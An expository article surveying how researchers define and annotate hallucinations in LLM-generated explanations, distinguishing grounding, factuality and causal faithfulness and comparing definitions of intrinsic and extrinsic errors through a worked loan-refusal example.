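# Measuring hallucination in LLM-generated explanations: intrinsic and extrinsic errors against the inputs

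## What does it mean to check an explanation against its inputs?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to a prompt. People often ask these models to explain why a bank turned down a loan, why a school put a student in remedial classes, or why the model itself chose answer B over answer A. The explanations usually read well, but they can contain statements that the model's input doesn't support, which researchers call hallucinations. One way to count them is to check whether a reader could derive each statement from the material the model had when it wrote the explanation.

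Researchers usually check generated text for hallucinations by comparing it with its source. This was by far the most common standard in the 64 human evaluations surveyed in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025). Only seven papers compared the text with outside knowledge, and the standard was unclear in eleven.

Nearly half of those evaluations concerned summaries, which should add nothing to their sources, but an explanation often has to add information that its input doesn't contain. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) define a free-text explanation as a justification in ordinary language that can go beyond the words of the input. They distinguish it from a highlight, which only marks the parts of the input that matter, and from a structured explanation, which must follow constraints such as a fixed set of inference rules. In one of their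 examples, one sentence describes a race dog running on a track and another describes the same dog running around his yard. The correct label for the pair is "contradiction", and the free-text explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard, which is a good explanation even though neither sentence states it.

Anyone who checks an explanation against its inputs has to decide how much general knowledge a reader may use. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, give the example "He wears shorts because he is in Malta", which makes sense only to a listener who knows that Malta is warm. They left reliance on common sense out of their annotation study, noting that raters in a preliminary round had agreed poorly on whether an explanation relied on it.

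### Explaining one's own answer, or another system's

In the simplest setting, the model that made the decision also explains it. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks Llama 2, an LLM from Meta, whether a candidate's résumé suits a senior software engineering post. The model answers no and explains that the candidate lacks extensive experience and has limited education. The inputs to that explanation are the résumé, the question and the model's own answer.

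An explanation can support a model's answer and still contradict the input. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) tested explanations given before the answer and after it. In one example, the question was how many chapters a manga artist's best-known series has. The passage gave 24 for that series and 64 for a different title. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, explained that the series has 64 chapters and answered 64. On simple synthetic puzzles, when InstructGPT answered first and explained afterwards, 95.2% of its explanations supported its answer, but only 51.6% stuck to the facts of the puzzle. InstructGPT is obsolete, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that an explanation that supports its answer also matches the input.

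In the other setting, a separate system makes the decision and the LLM only puts it into words. The system is typically a statistical model that scores people from a table of data. The LLM receives that data along with feature attributions, which are numbers showing how much each item raised or lowered the score. SHAP, the most widely used method for computing them, averages an item's effect on the prediction over all possible combinations of items. A loan applicant learns very little from a value such as +0.135, so *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023; XAI is explainable AI) proposed turning SHAP values into narratives that a lay reader can follow.

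The inputs to an explanation have to include everything the LLM received: data, documents, the decision itself and the wording of the prompt. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave LLMs prompts that described the dataset and explained what SHAP values mean. The prompts listed the person's details beside averages or distributions for accepted people, gave the predicted probability and the threshold for refusal, and ranked the three items with the largest attributions. The researchers also told the LLMs that the scoring model had not used protected attributes, which in the student dataset included health. Some of the LLMs still presented a student's poor health as a cause of the outcome. An annotator who saw only the attributions could conclude only that the health claim lacked support, but one who saw the whole prompt could tell that the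 prompt ruled it out.

The inputs can take forms other than a table of numbers. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) rates narratives about software agents against both a structured report and the trace, the log of what the agent did. A sentence could pass one comparison and fail the other, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the annotators had. One study can also cover both settings. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) collected two kinds of text for each of three question-answering models, rationales from the model itself and attributions that another LLM had rewritten as a fluent sentence. The rewriting model was told to add no information to the evidence it received, so its task was almost purely one of grounding.

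### A refused loan

A small constructed case will make the distinctions easier to hold on to. A lender refuses a loan, and an LLM has to explain the refusal. It receives the following:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Decision | loan refused |
| Income | 28,000 |
| Debt | 12,000 |
| Attribution of debt | -0.30 |
| Attribution of income | -0.12 |
| Attribution of length of employment | +0.05 |

A negative attribution pushed the decision towards refusal and a positive one towards approval. The LLM writes:

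> Debt was the main reason for the refusal. The applicant's debt exceeds 40% of income. Short employment counted against the applicant. The applicant missed two payments last year. Lenders usually regard such debt as risky.

Each of these sentences is a claim, a single statement that a reader can judge on its own. Sentences in real explanations often contain two or three claims.

### Grounding, factuality and causal faithfulness

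A reader might want to know at least three things about the sentence that mentions missed payments, and would have to look in a different place for each.

An explanation is grounded when all its claims are derivable from the inputs alone. The annotator checks each claim against the two amounts, the three attributions and the decision. A claim is derivable if the inputs state it, or if it follows from them by paraphrase, arithmetic or an inference that the annotation guidelines allow. A claim that is not derivable either misrepresents the inputs (an intrinsic error) or has no support in them (an extrinsic error).

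Factuality is a matter of the world. To settle it, someone would have to get hold of the applicant's payment history.

Causal faithfulness concerns how the model reached its decision. Suppose the applicant did miss two payments. If the scoring model had no access to payment records, the missed payments cannot be why it refused the loan. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe this property as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests faithfulness by measuring whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

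The answers can differ in almost any combination. If the lender's file wrongly records a debt of 12,000 where the applicant owes 2,000, a sentence that repeats the 12,000 is grounded but false. If the LLM added that interest rates rose in the spring, the claim might well be true, but it would be ungrounded because the inputs contain nothing about interest rates. And if the attributions misrepresented the scoring model, an explanation could match every attribution and still give the wrong reason for the refusal. A grounding check tests only the link from the attributions to the text, not the link from the scoring model to the attributions.

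Researchers use these terms inconsistently. "Faithfulness" causes the most confusion because it is a standard name for both grounding and causal faithfulness. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that many researchers confuse the two. *How good is my story?* (2024) first explains that faithfulness refers to the inner workings of a model, then uses the word for the agreement between a narrative and its SHAP values. The use of "factuality" also varies. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reserves it for truth about the world, but acknowledges that other work treats the source text as the "fact". *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) reports what it calls a factuality score, although its benchmark prompts tell models to answer only from a supplied document.

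| Property | Standard of comparison | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | the inputs | "faithfulness" (Van den Bulck and colleagues; *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*); "factuality" (Ye and Durrett); "input faithfulness" (*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*) |
| Factuality | the world | "factuality" (*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*) |
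| Causal faithfulness | the process behind the decision | "faithfulness" (Jacovi and Goldberg); "interpretability-faithfulness" (Madsen and colleagues); "reasoning faithfulness" (*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*) |

A paper that reports "95% faithful explanations" may have shown that the explanations agree with a table, or that they reveal how a model works. The only way to tell which is to look at what the researchers compared the explanations with.

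### Why anyone measures grounding

Causal faithfulness is arguably what the refused applicant cares about most, and US law requires it. In *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official interpretation of the rule on credit refusals, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) states that the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose the actual reason, such as the age of a car, even when its connection with creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant. Checking an explanation against its inputs is a weaker test, so its use needs to be justified.

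Errors at this level already do harm, because readers act on what they read. An applicant who is told they were rejected because of debt may pay off debt before trying again, and that effort is wasted if the letter names the wrong item. Applicants also have trouble spotting these mistakes. Van den Bulck and colleagues describe a recurring error they call a plausible falsehood, a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the attributions. In one of their datasets, an LLM told employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and warn that a fluent one may mislead more than no explanation would.

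Experiments with users suggest that people rely on these texts, though this doesn't always harm their decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations appeared to make participants rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions meaningfully more accurate. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants rated how much an explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to after-the-fact explanations that came from a completely independent process. The more an explanation convinced people that the answer was right, the worse they became at catching wrong answers.

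*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), by contrast, reports better results with explanations. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, participants with LLM explanations reached 72.5% accuracy, against 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's prediction. They also recovered from the AI's errors more often, in 47.5% of cases against 27.5%. The task may explain some of the difference in findings, because an LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument, whereas a loan applicant usually cannot see the attributions at all. Whether explanations help or hurt, their accuracy is worth measuring because they change what people do.

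Grounding checks are also practical because they need only the inputs and the text. An auditor can run one on a model whose developer publishes no details, and a regulator can check refusal letters against the files behind them. Causal faithfulness has no such reference to check against. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge it by reading, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They conclude that human judgement should not be part of its evaluation. This objection does not apply to grounding, because annotators who compare a sentence with a table do not have to guess what happened inside the model.

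Some of this comparison can be automated. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses an LLM to extract the rank, direction and value that each narrative gives for every item, then compares these with the SHAP table. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a similar procedure and found the extraction fully correct for 94 of the 100 narratives they checked by hand. The procedure suits claims that correspond to a cell in the table, but it is much less useful for a sentence like the one about how lenders usually regard debt. *How good is my story?* acknowledges that LLMs add assumptions that nobody can check against the SHAP values, and resorts to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Perplexity can flag an odd sentence, but an unsupported claim need not be odd. Researchers still mostly ask people to decide whether a particular claim follows from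 particular inputs.

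## How are intrinsic errors separated from extrinsic ones?

An annotator who finds that a claim isn't derivable from the inputs can also record whether the error is intrinsic or extrinsic. Researchers disagree about how to separate the two, so the same claim can count as intrinsic in one paper and extrinsic in another.

### Sorting errors by where the material came from

The distinction goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The paper counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the article. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article did not count as unsupported. It then sorted the hallucinations by where their material came from. A hallucination is intrinsic if it misrepresents terms or concepts from the article, and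 extrinsic if it adds material from elsewhere.

Their main example is an article about Zac Goldsmith, a British member of parliament who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system began its summary with "Former London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith". The article mentions candidates and the mayoralty but doesn't confirm that Goldsmith had run before, so the researchers labelled the phrase intrinsic. Another system used the name Nigel, which isn't in the article, and they labelled that extrinsic. They also labelled the year 2016 extrinsic, although the third system that added it had dated the election correctly and the BBC's own summary included it too.

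Extrinsic hallucinations were far more common than intrinsic ones. Depending on the system, 63.3% to 71.5% of summaries contained at least one extrinsic hallucination, while 16.9% to 19.9% contained at least one intrinsic hallucination.

Sorting errors by origin appeals to people who want to know why a model fails. Maynez and colleagues suspected that a model with a poor internal representation of the document would make intrinsic errors, while one that made little use of the document would generate text freely and make extrinsic ones. Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi (2026), in *Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization*, kept these definitions for summaries by recent LLMs because the definitions describe how the model went wrong. In their example of an intrinsic error, police questioned a man called Lewis after a woman reported him, but in the summary the woman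 questioned him. Everyone in the summary comes from the article, but the woman has the wrong role.

### Sorting errors by contradiction

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, published two years after the BBC study, cited it but defined the types differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Suppose that, according to the source, the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. Dating the approval to 2021 in a summary would be an intrinsic error, and adding that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine would be an extrinsic one. An example closer to the loan case uses a table of basketball results, which lists the Houston Rockets with 18 wins and 5 losses. Reporting 18 wins and 4 losses is an intrinsic error, and adding that Houston has won six of its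 last seven games is an extrinsic one.

These definitions correspond to the labels of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one text, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two can't both be true, and neutral otherwise. The two sentences about the race dog are such a pair. For an explanation, the inputs are the premise (I) and a claim it makes is the hypothesis (c). *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) illustrates the logic with a weather report whose input says only that the temperature is above 22°C. In the table below, ⊨ means the right-hand side follows from the left, and ¬ means "not".

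| Relation | NLI label | Result of the check | Weather example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I ⊨ c | entailment | derivable | "above 21°C" |
| I ⊨ ¬c | contradiction | intrinsic error | "below 22°C" |
| neither | neutral | extrinsic error | "above 23°C", "below 25°C" |

Both claims in the bottom row may be true, but they are extrinsic because the input neither confirms nor contradicts them. Van Deemter objects that this category groups different problems together. "Above 23°C" keeps everything in the input and adds to it, whereas "below 25°C" adds something but also leaves out information that was in the input.

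Statements in ordinary language are harder to classify than statements of temperature. For example, it is unclear whether "it's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22°C. Van Deemter doubts that current NLI methods can settle such cases, and asks how to treat information that isn't in the input but is very probable given it. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, raises the same problem for computer-written notes of medical consultations, which can contain likely but uncertain inferences. Under strict logic, all of these are neutral and therefore extrinsic.

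Contradiction labels, too, often rely on background assumptions that the inputs don't state. For an input that lists a restaurant's food as Italian, van Deemter treats "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" as a contradiction, but that holds only if a restaurant can't be both Italian and Norwegian.

### Where the two definitions disagree

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* changes the definition, which is easy to miss because it presents its categories as following earlier work. The definitions differ because a model can misuse the document's own words without contradicting it, and can contradict it with a word from outside. The examples from the news summaries cover all four combinations of where the words come from and whether they contradict the document.

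| Content of the summary | Material from the article? | Relation to the article | Type by origin | Type by contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman questioned Lewis | yes | contradiction | intrinsic | intrinsic |
| "Former London mayoral candidate" | yes | neutral | intrinsic | extrinsic |
| "Nigel" Goldsmith | no | contradiction | extrinsic | intrinsic |
| The election was in 2016 | no | neutral | extrinsic | extrinsic |

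The article neither confirms nor contradicts the claim that Goldsmith was a former candidate, so the phrase is an extrinsic error by the later definition. "Nigel" changes from extrinsic to intrinsic, because the article gives his first name as Zac. Even in the Ebola example, the year 2021 would arguably be extrinsic by the 2020 definition, because it appears nowhere in the source.

Maynez and colleagues trained an NLI classifier on their own annotations, labelling faithful summaries "entailment" and all others "neutral", including those with intrinsic hallucinations. They therefore didn't equate intrinsic errors with contradictions.

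The later definition is more practical for checking explanations. An annotator needs only the claim and the inputs to apply it, but often can't tell how an error arose. If an explanation put the loan applicant's debt at 15,000, nobody could tell from the text whether the LLM had misread the 12,000 or made up a number. The table contradicts the claim either way. It would be odd to put that mistake in the same class as the claim about missed payments, since the table contains nothing about them.

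### Errors measured against the training data

A third usage compares output with the model's training data instead of its inputs. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with that data. Bang and Ji had both worked on the 2022 survey, and they and their colleagues changed the definition because people now often ask LLMs questions without supplying a document, which leaves no source to check the answer against. One test in *HalluLens* asks each model 5,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia, on the assumption that the model saw Wikipedia in training. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave wrong answers to 45.15% of the questions it didn't decline. This rate measures how well a model recalls what it has learned, so it shouldn't be compared with the rate of extrinsic errors in a set of refusal letters.

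Bang and colleagues also change the meaning of "intrinsic", applying it to content that the input doesn't support as well as content that contradicts the input. The missed payments are an intrinsic error by their definition but extrinsic by both of the older ones. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) uses the same scheme. It tests for intrinsic hallucination partly by asking questions that the accompanying passage can't answer and checking whether a model invents an answer. Such an answer would usually be extrinsic by the 2022 definition, yet the paper credits its two categories to the 2022 survey.

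Other papers mix standards when they define extrinsic errors. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes extrinsic text as both inconsistent with the training data and impossible to support or refute from the input. A claim can meet one condition and fail the other. Huang et al. (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call output extrinsic when neither the source nor an external knowledge base can verify it, so a true statement that anyone could look up would not count as extrinsic.

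The choice of definition affects what researchers conclude about detecting errors. Hajji and colleagues tested methods that sample several answers from a model and measure how much the answers vary. These methods detected extrinsic hallucinations well but generally failed on intrinsic ones. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compared methods for measuring a model's uncertainty and found that their ranking stayed much the same whether a response conflicted with the supplied evidence or had no basis in it. These findings are compatible because Hajji and colleagues treat an extrinsic error as a failure of the model's memory, whereas both error types in the 2026 comparison concern the evidence in the prompt.

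Many researchers don't separate the two types. Of the 64 human evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed, 24 treated hallucination as a single phenomenon. The evaluations were generally vague about whether a claim had to contradict the source to count as a hallucination or could just lack support. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that the field still has no agreed definition of hallucination, and that the share of papers that define the term has fallen steadily since 2021.

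### Labels for the loan explanation

The five claims about the refused loan receive these labels:

| Claim | By origin | By contradiction | By training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt was the main reason for the refusal. | derivable | derivable | derivable |
| The applicant's debt exceeds 40% of income. | derivable | derivable | derivable |
| Short employment counted against the applicant. | intrinsic | intrinsic | intrinsic |
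| The applicant missed two payments last year. | extrinsic | extrinsic | intrinsic |
| Lenders usually regard such debt as risky. | extrinsic | extrinsic | intrinsic |

The claim about the main reason is a paraphrase, because debt has the largest attribution, -0.30, and it is negative. Labeling it this way assumes that the guidelines let annotators read an attribution as a reason. Otherwise, no explanation of this sort could pass.

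The claim that the debt exceeds 40% of income follows from the inputs, even though an annotator who searched the table for "40%" wouldn't find it. The debt is 12,000 and the income is 28,000, so the debt is about 42.9% of income. If the LLM had written "exceeds 45%", the same division would show an intrinsic error.

A separate problem is that readers may well conclude from the sentence that the lender has a 40% limit, which the inputs don't mention. Van Deemter argues that a check should take such implications into account. Reiter gives a similar case from a computer-written basketball report, which said that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter counts a statement that leads readers to believe something false as a hallucination, even when it is literally true. Annotators who followed him would accept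 the arithmetic but still object to the sentence if the lender had no 40% limit.

The employment claim contradicts the inputs, because length of employment has an attribution of +0.05 and so pushed towards approval. The word "short" is a smaller problem, because the table gives the attribution but not the length itself. An annotator who split the sentence would therefore label "the applicant's employment was short" as extrinsic and "it counted against the applicant" as intrinsic. If the sentence can have only one label, intrinsic seems better, since the inputs show that the second part is wrong.

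The claim about missed payments is the simplest case. It is extrinsic because the inputs contain nothing about payment history, and it would be extrinsic even if the applicant had missed payments.

The last claim is the hardest to label because almost everyone would accept it. The negative attribution shows how one scoring model treated one applicant's debt, not what lenders usually think. The claim is therefore neutral with respect to the inputs, so it is an extrinsic error even though it is true. If the guidelines let annotators use common knowledge, it would be derivable. Under the training-data definition, it is intrinsic because the input doesn't support it, but not extrinsic, since plenty of text about lending agrees with it.

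### Benign, questionable and badly paraphrased

The remark about lenders seems less serious than an invented payment history. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li et al., 2025) adds categories for such cases. It contains summaries by ten LLMs, chosen mostly because automatic detectors disagreed about them. A hallucination is "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it and a reader would find it acceptable or welcome. It is "questionable" if people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination. All other hallucinations are "unwanted", and only these are divided into intrinsic and extrinsic. The remark about lenders would probably be benign, and the 40% claim, which could be read as implying a limit, might be questionable.

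The models' ranking depended on which categories of hallucination were counted. When Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted hallucinations, 48.0% of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, contained one, which tied it for third-best of the ten models. When they also counted questionable and benign cases, the figure rose to 82.7% and the model dropped to seventh. GPT-4o's figure rose from 40.0% to 66.7%, but it dropped only from first to second. These percentages are high because the benchmark consists of difficult cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop in rank shows that a model can look worse because it adds background that readers might like.

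An extrinsic hallucination in this scheme must also be non-factual, so annotators have to check claims against outside facts as well as the passage, and the label no longer measures grounding alone. Whether something is benign also depends on the reader. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage that says water has a smell. "Water is odorless" is true but contradicts the passage, so it could be benign if the reader wanted the facts, or an unwanted intrinsic error if the reader wanted an accurate summary. Agreement among their annotators fell when these borderline labels were counted.

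Tanaka and colleagues added a category for a different reason. In their study of Japanese news summaries, they kept finding sentences whose rewording shifted the meaning without misusing the article's facts or inventing new ones. One article reported a suggestion that Pakistan might lose preferential treatment from the United States, and an LLM turned it into a warning. They call this a paraphrase error and count it as unfaithful but not as a hallucination, so that users of the dataset can include it or leave it out.

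This mistake is easy to make in explanations of decisions. "Debt counted against the applicant" can easily become the much stronger "debt ruled the applicant out". In strict NLI terms, the stronger version doesn't follow from the attributions, so it would be an extrinsic error. That may be logically correct, but it puts an overstatement in the same class as a fabrication.

An error's type doesn't show how harmful it is. Reiter points out that falsely recording that a patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, whereas the same mistake about the patient's wife probably wouldn't affect the patient's care.

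### Should a true addition count as an error?

Maynez and colleagues thought that true additions were acceptable if they improved a summary. They noted that a good sports report relies on the writer's understanding of the game. But they found that their systems rarely added anything true. Annotators with access to Wikipedia and Google checked the 1,869 summaries that contained a hallucination, and the researchers concluded that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous.

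That figure needs care because the annotators judged whole summaries, and a summary counted as factual only if all three agreed. A correct addition therefore got no credit if anything else in the summary was wrong. One system's summary correctly supplied the year 2016 but also named a Conservative politician, "Zac Goldwin", who doesn't exist. The results also varied by system. The best one, which used the early pretrained language model BERT, made extrinsic additions in 64.1% of its summaries. Summaries that had such additions and were still factual made up 6.6% of its total, or roughly one in ten of those with additions. For the weakest system on this measure, the share was about one in thirty.

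A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) got a very different result in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. They labelled individual names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries by BART, a leading summarisation model at the time. Of the 862 extrinsic ones, 441 were true and 421 were not. The 421 included items they could neither prove nor disprove, so the true share may have been higher. In one case, the article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and BART correctly added his first name and his position as President of the European Commission. Both the model and the unit of counting had changed since 2020, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement was real. I don't expect either figure to hold for today's LLMs, which store far more factual knowledge.

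The BBC's own summaries are another reason not to count every addition as an error. Maynez and colleagues found extrinsic material in 73.1% of them, more than in the output of any of the four systems, so counting every addition would rate professional journalists as less faithful than the machines. The figure is partly an artefact, because each "summary" was the article's opening sentence, where journalists often put facts that they don't repeat later. But it shows that people who know a subject routinely add to their sources. Explanations need such additions even more than summaries do, as the race-dog example showed.

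Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, go further and count only false claims as hallucinations. An evaluator first specifies a reference, which might be a document, a database or the world at large, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim is then true, false or unknown relative to that reference. If the reference is the loan inputs, the claim about missed payments is unknown, so it would not count as a hallucination. An evaluator could check the claim by adding the applicant's payment history to the reference, but one who has only the inputs could not count it as a hallucination even if it were fabricated.

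The main reason to count true additions as errors is that nobody can verify them from the inputs. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* gives this as the reason most researchers treat extrinsic content with caution, even though some of it is correct and useful. Tolerance for such content is relatively high in open-ended conversation, where a system also has to be engaging, and very low in summarisation and in turning data into text. Writing an explanation from a table of attributions is close to turning data into text.

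In an explanation, unlike in a summary, a true addition can still be a false reason for the decision, as the missed payments might be. The remark about how lenders regard debt is less risky because it helps the reader understand a reason that the inputs support. It therefore makes sense to label both claims extrinsic but count general background separately from claims about the person or the decision. A single extrinsic rate can make an LLM that explains why debt matters look as bad as one that invents a payment history.

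## How do annotators decide whether a claim follows from the inputs?

A careful reader can argue at length about whether five sentences on a loan follow from the inputs. A study needs several annotators to label hundreds of texts the same way, so researchers have to write a procedure and teach it to them.

In an early study, Maynez and colleagues randomly picked 500 BBC articles and took five one-sentence summaries of each, four by computer systems and one by the BBC. For each of the 2,500 pairs of article and summary, three trained annotators fluent in English marked every stretch of words that the article didn't support, then labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. The researchers told them firmly not to confuse this with judging the summary's quality. Before the main study, the researchers ran two pilots on articles that they left out of the final data.

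Checking an explanation takes the same steps, but two of them are harder. The inputs may be numbers that annotators don't know how to read, and a good explanation usually relies on general knowledge that the inputs don't state.

### Fixing the inputs

Researchers first have to decide what counts as the inputs, then show annotators all of them and nothing else. In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), annotators checked nearly 18,000 responses that six LLMs wrote from supplied material. In one task, the LLMs described a restaurant or bar using data fields and up to three customer reviews. Annotators saw the same fields and reviews on one page with all six descriptions. Without the reviews, they would have had to mark every customer's opinion as unsupported.

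*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives full guidelines for a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). "Attributable" here means derivable and is unrelated to feature attributions. One of the paper's tasks, writing captions for tables, is close to explaining a decision from a table of feature attributions. The source for a caption is the table plus its title, section heading and any accompanying text. Some cells are highlighted as the intended focus, but a caption that draws on other cells can still pass. Annotators must ignore whether the table is correct.

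Even with the whole table in view, annotators need to know how to read it. One caption credited the baseball player Manny Trillo with 1,780 hits and 1,562 stolen bases, but the table had 1,780 under "G" (games) and 1,562 under "H" (hits). An annotator who didn't know the abbreviations could easily have missed the mistake. Similarly, the loan table doesn't show that a negative attribution pushes towards refusal. If the researchers give annotators a key, they should give it to the LLM too. Otherwise the annotators are checking the explanation against information that wasn't in the LLM's input.

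Annotators also need a rule for empty fields. In the restaurant data, "null" meant that the information was missing, but some LLMs treated it as "no" and wrote, for instance, that a place didn't take reservations. Niu and colleagues counted these cases as errors and tagged them so that others could leave them out. The tag covered 209 of the 354 errors in GPT-4's descriptions, but only 69 of the 384 in GPT-3.5's. The two models look about equally unreliable when the tagged errors are included, but leaving them out reduces the totals to 145 for GPT-4 and 315 for GPT-3.5.

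### Choosing the unit

Annotators can label a whole explanation, a sentence, a single claim, or a span, which is any stretch of words they choose to mark. The loan explanation gives a different result for each, even if nobody disagrees about what is wrong with it:

| Unit | Result for the loan explanation |
|---|---|
| Whole explanation | 1 of 1 fails |
| Sentence | 3 of 5 fail |
| Claim, with the employment sentence split in two | 4 of 6 fail |
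| Span | 3 or 4 spans, depending on where the annotator starts and stops |

Counting extrinsic material by summary, span or word can also change which system looks better. Maynez and colleagues compared a system that could copy words from the article with one that used BERT. The copying system had slightly fewer summaries with extrinsic material (63.3% against 64.1%) and fewer extrinsic spans (1,424 against 1,520). But its spans tended to be longer, and annotators marked 12,075 of its words as extrinsic, against 9,302 for the BERT system.

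Smaller units show where an explanation goes wrong, but annotators label them less consistently. Two annotators in the *RAGTruth* study agreed on 91.8% of whole responses and on 78.8% of spans. Rashkin and colleagues asked annotators for a single yes or no on whether the source supported the whole output. They reasoned that one unsupported span is enough to make the output fail. They also noted that two statements can each match the source but together give a false picture, for instance by putting events in the wrong order. Their approach is simple, but it treats an explanation with one wrong word the same as one that is wrong throughout.

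Annotators who judge sentences or claims separately still need their context. "Lenders usually regard such debt as risky" means little on its own, since "such debt" refers to an earlier sentence. Rashkin and colleagues handle this with the explicature, a paraphrase that makes sense on its own and is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original sentence in context. If someone asks how old George Harrison was when *Wonderwall Music* came out and a system replies "25 years old", the annotator checks the full statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. In the loan example, the explicature would have to specify whether "such debt" means any debt, debt above 40% of income, or this applicant's 12,000, because annotators who interpret the phrase differently are checking different claims.

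Some text is too vague to paraphrase, so annotators using AIS first read the output without the source and say whether they understand all of it. "Mikhnevich and Avdeyeva finished with 19.66 metres" fails because a reader can't tell what they finished. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at this stage, since annotators may use it to fill in what a vague sentence leaves out without noticing. Hiding the source is particularly appropriate for refusal letters, because the applicant usually has only the letter.

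### What "according to the inputs" allows

Under AIS, a statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a generic hearer would accept "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence. Once annotators understand a statement, they put "According to *P*" in front of it and judge whether the result is accurate. For example, "According to the lender's data, the applicant's debt exceeds 40% of income" is accurate, but "According to the lender's data, lenders usually regard such debt as risky" isn't, because the data describe only one applicant.

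The test allows simple reasoning, including arithmetic. Annotators can work out Harrison's age from a passage that gives his date of birth and the album's release date. They can also accept a caption's claim that Albanians are the largest ethnic group in a town if the population table shows it, even though no cell contains the word "largest".

Under the guidelines, one unsupported part is enough to fail the whole output. If the source dates the opening of the New York subway to 1904, "late 1904" fails. So does wording that misleads, omits important context or changes a small detail. Rashkin and colleagues borrow journalism's standard of considering whether the source would agree with the interpretation. That would help with the overstatement "debt ruled the applicant out". The attribution table shows only that debt counted heavily, so an analyst who had written it would probably object.

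Human writers often make claims that don't follow from the inputs. Journalists wrote highlights for their own CNN and Daily Mail articles, and annotators judged only 54.1% of the highlights they could understand to be fully attributable to the article. One journalist wrote in a highlight that the football club Blackpool were bottom of their league but left this out of the article, perhaps expecting sports readers to know it.

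The "generic hearer" is an idealisation, and real annotators differ in what they know and assume. In one example, a system answered a question about the American politician Ann Veneman with a sentence about an award she had won. The source described the award but called the winner only "she" and "Veneman". Three of five annotators decided that the source didn't support a statement about Ann Veneman. Rashkin and colleagues accept that such differences are unavoidable, because annotators draw on their own knowledge of the world as texts become more complex.

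### What to do with background knowledge

The hardest instruction to write is the one that tells annotators what they may assume. As in the race dog example, an explanation of the loan decision may need a general rule that the inputs don't state, such as "people with heavy debts are more likely to miss repayments".

Under a strict rule, anything that doesn't follow from the inputs is an error, however well known it is. Niu and colleagues chose this rule because LLMs often get details wrong and because applications that supply documents usually tell the model to stick to them. If a recipe says only "onions", an LLM that writes "cooked onions" makes an error. Niu and colleagues' category for subtle additions explicitly includes commonly observed norms, so it would cover the remark about lenders.

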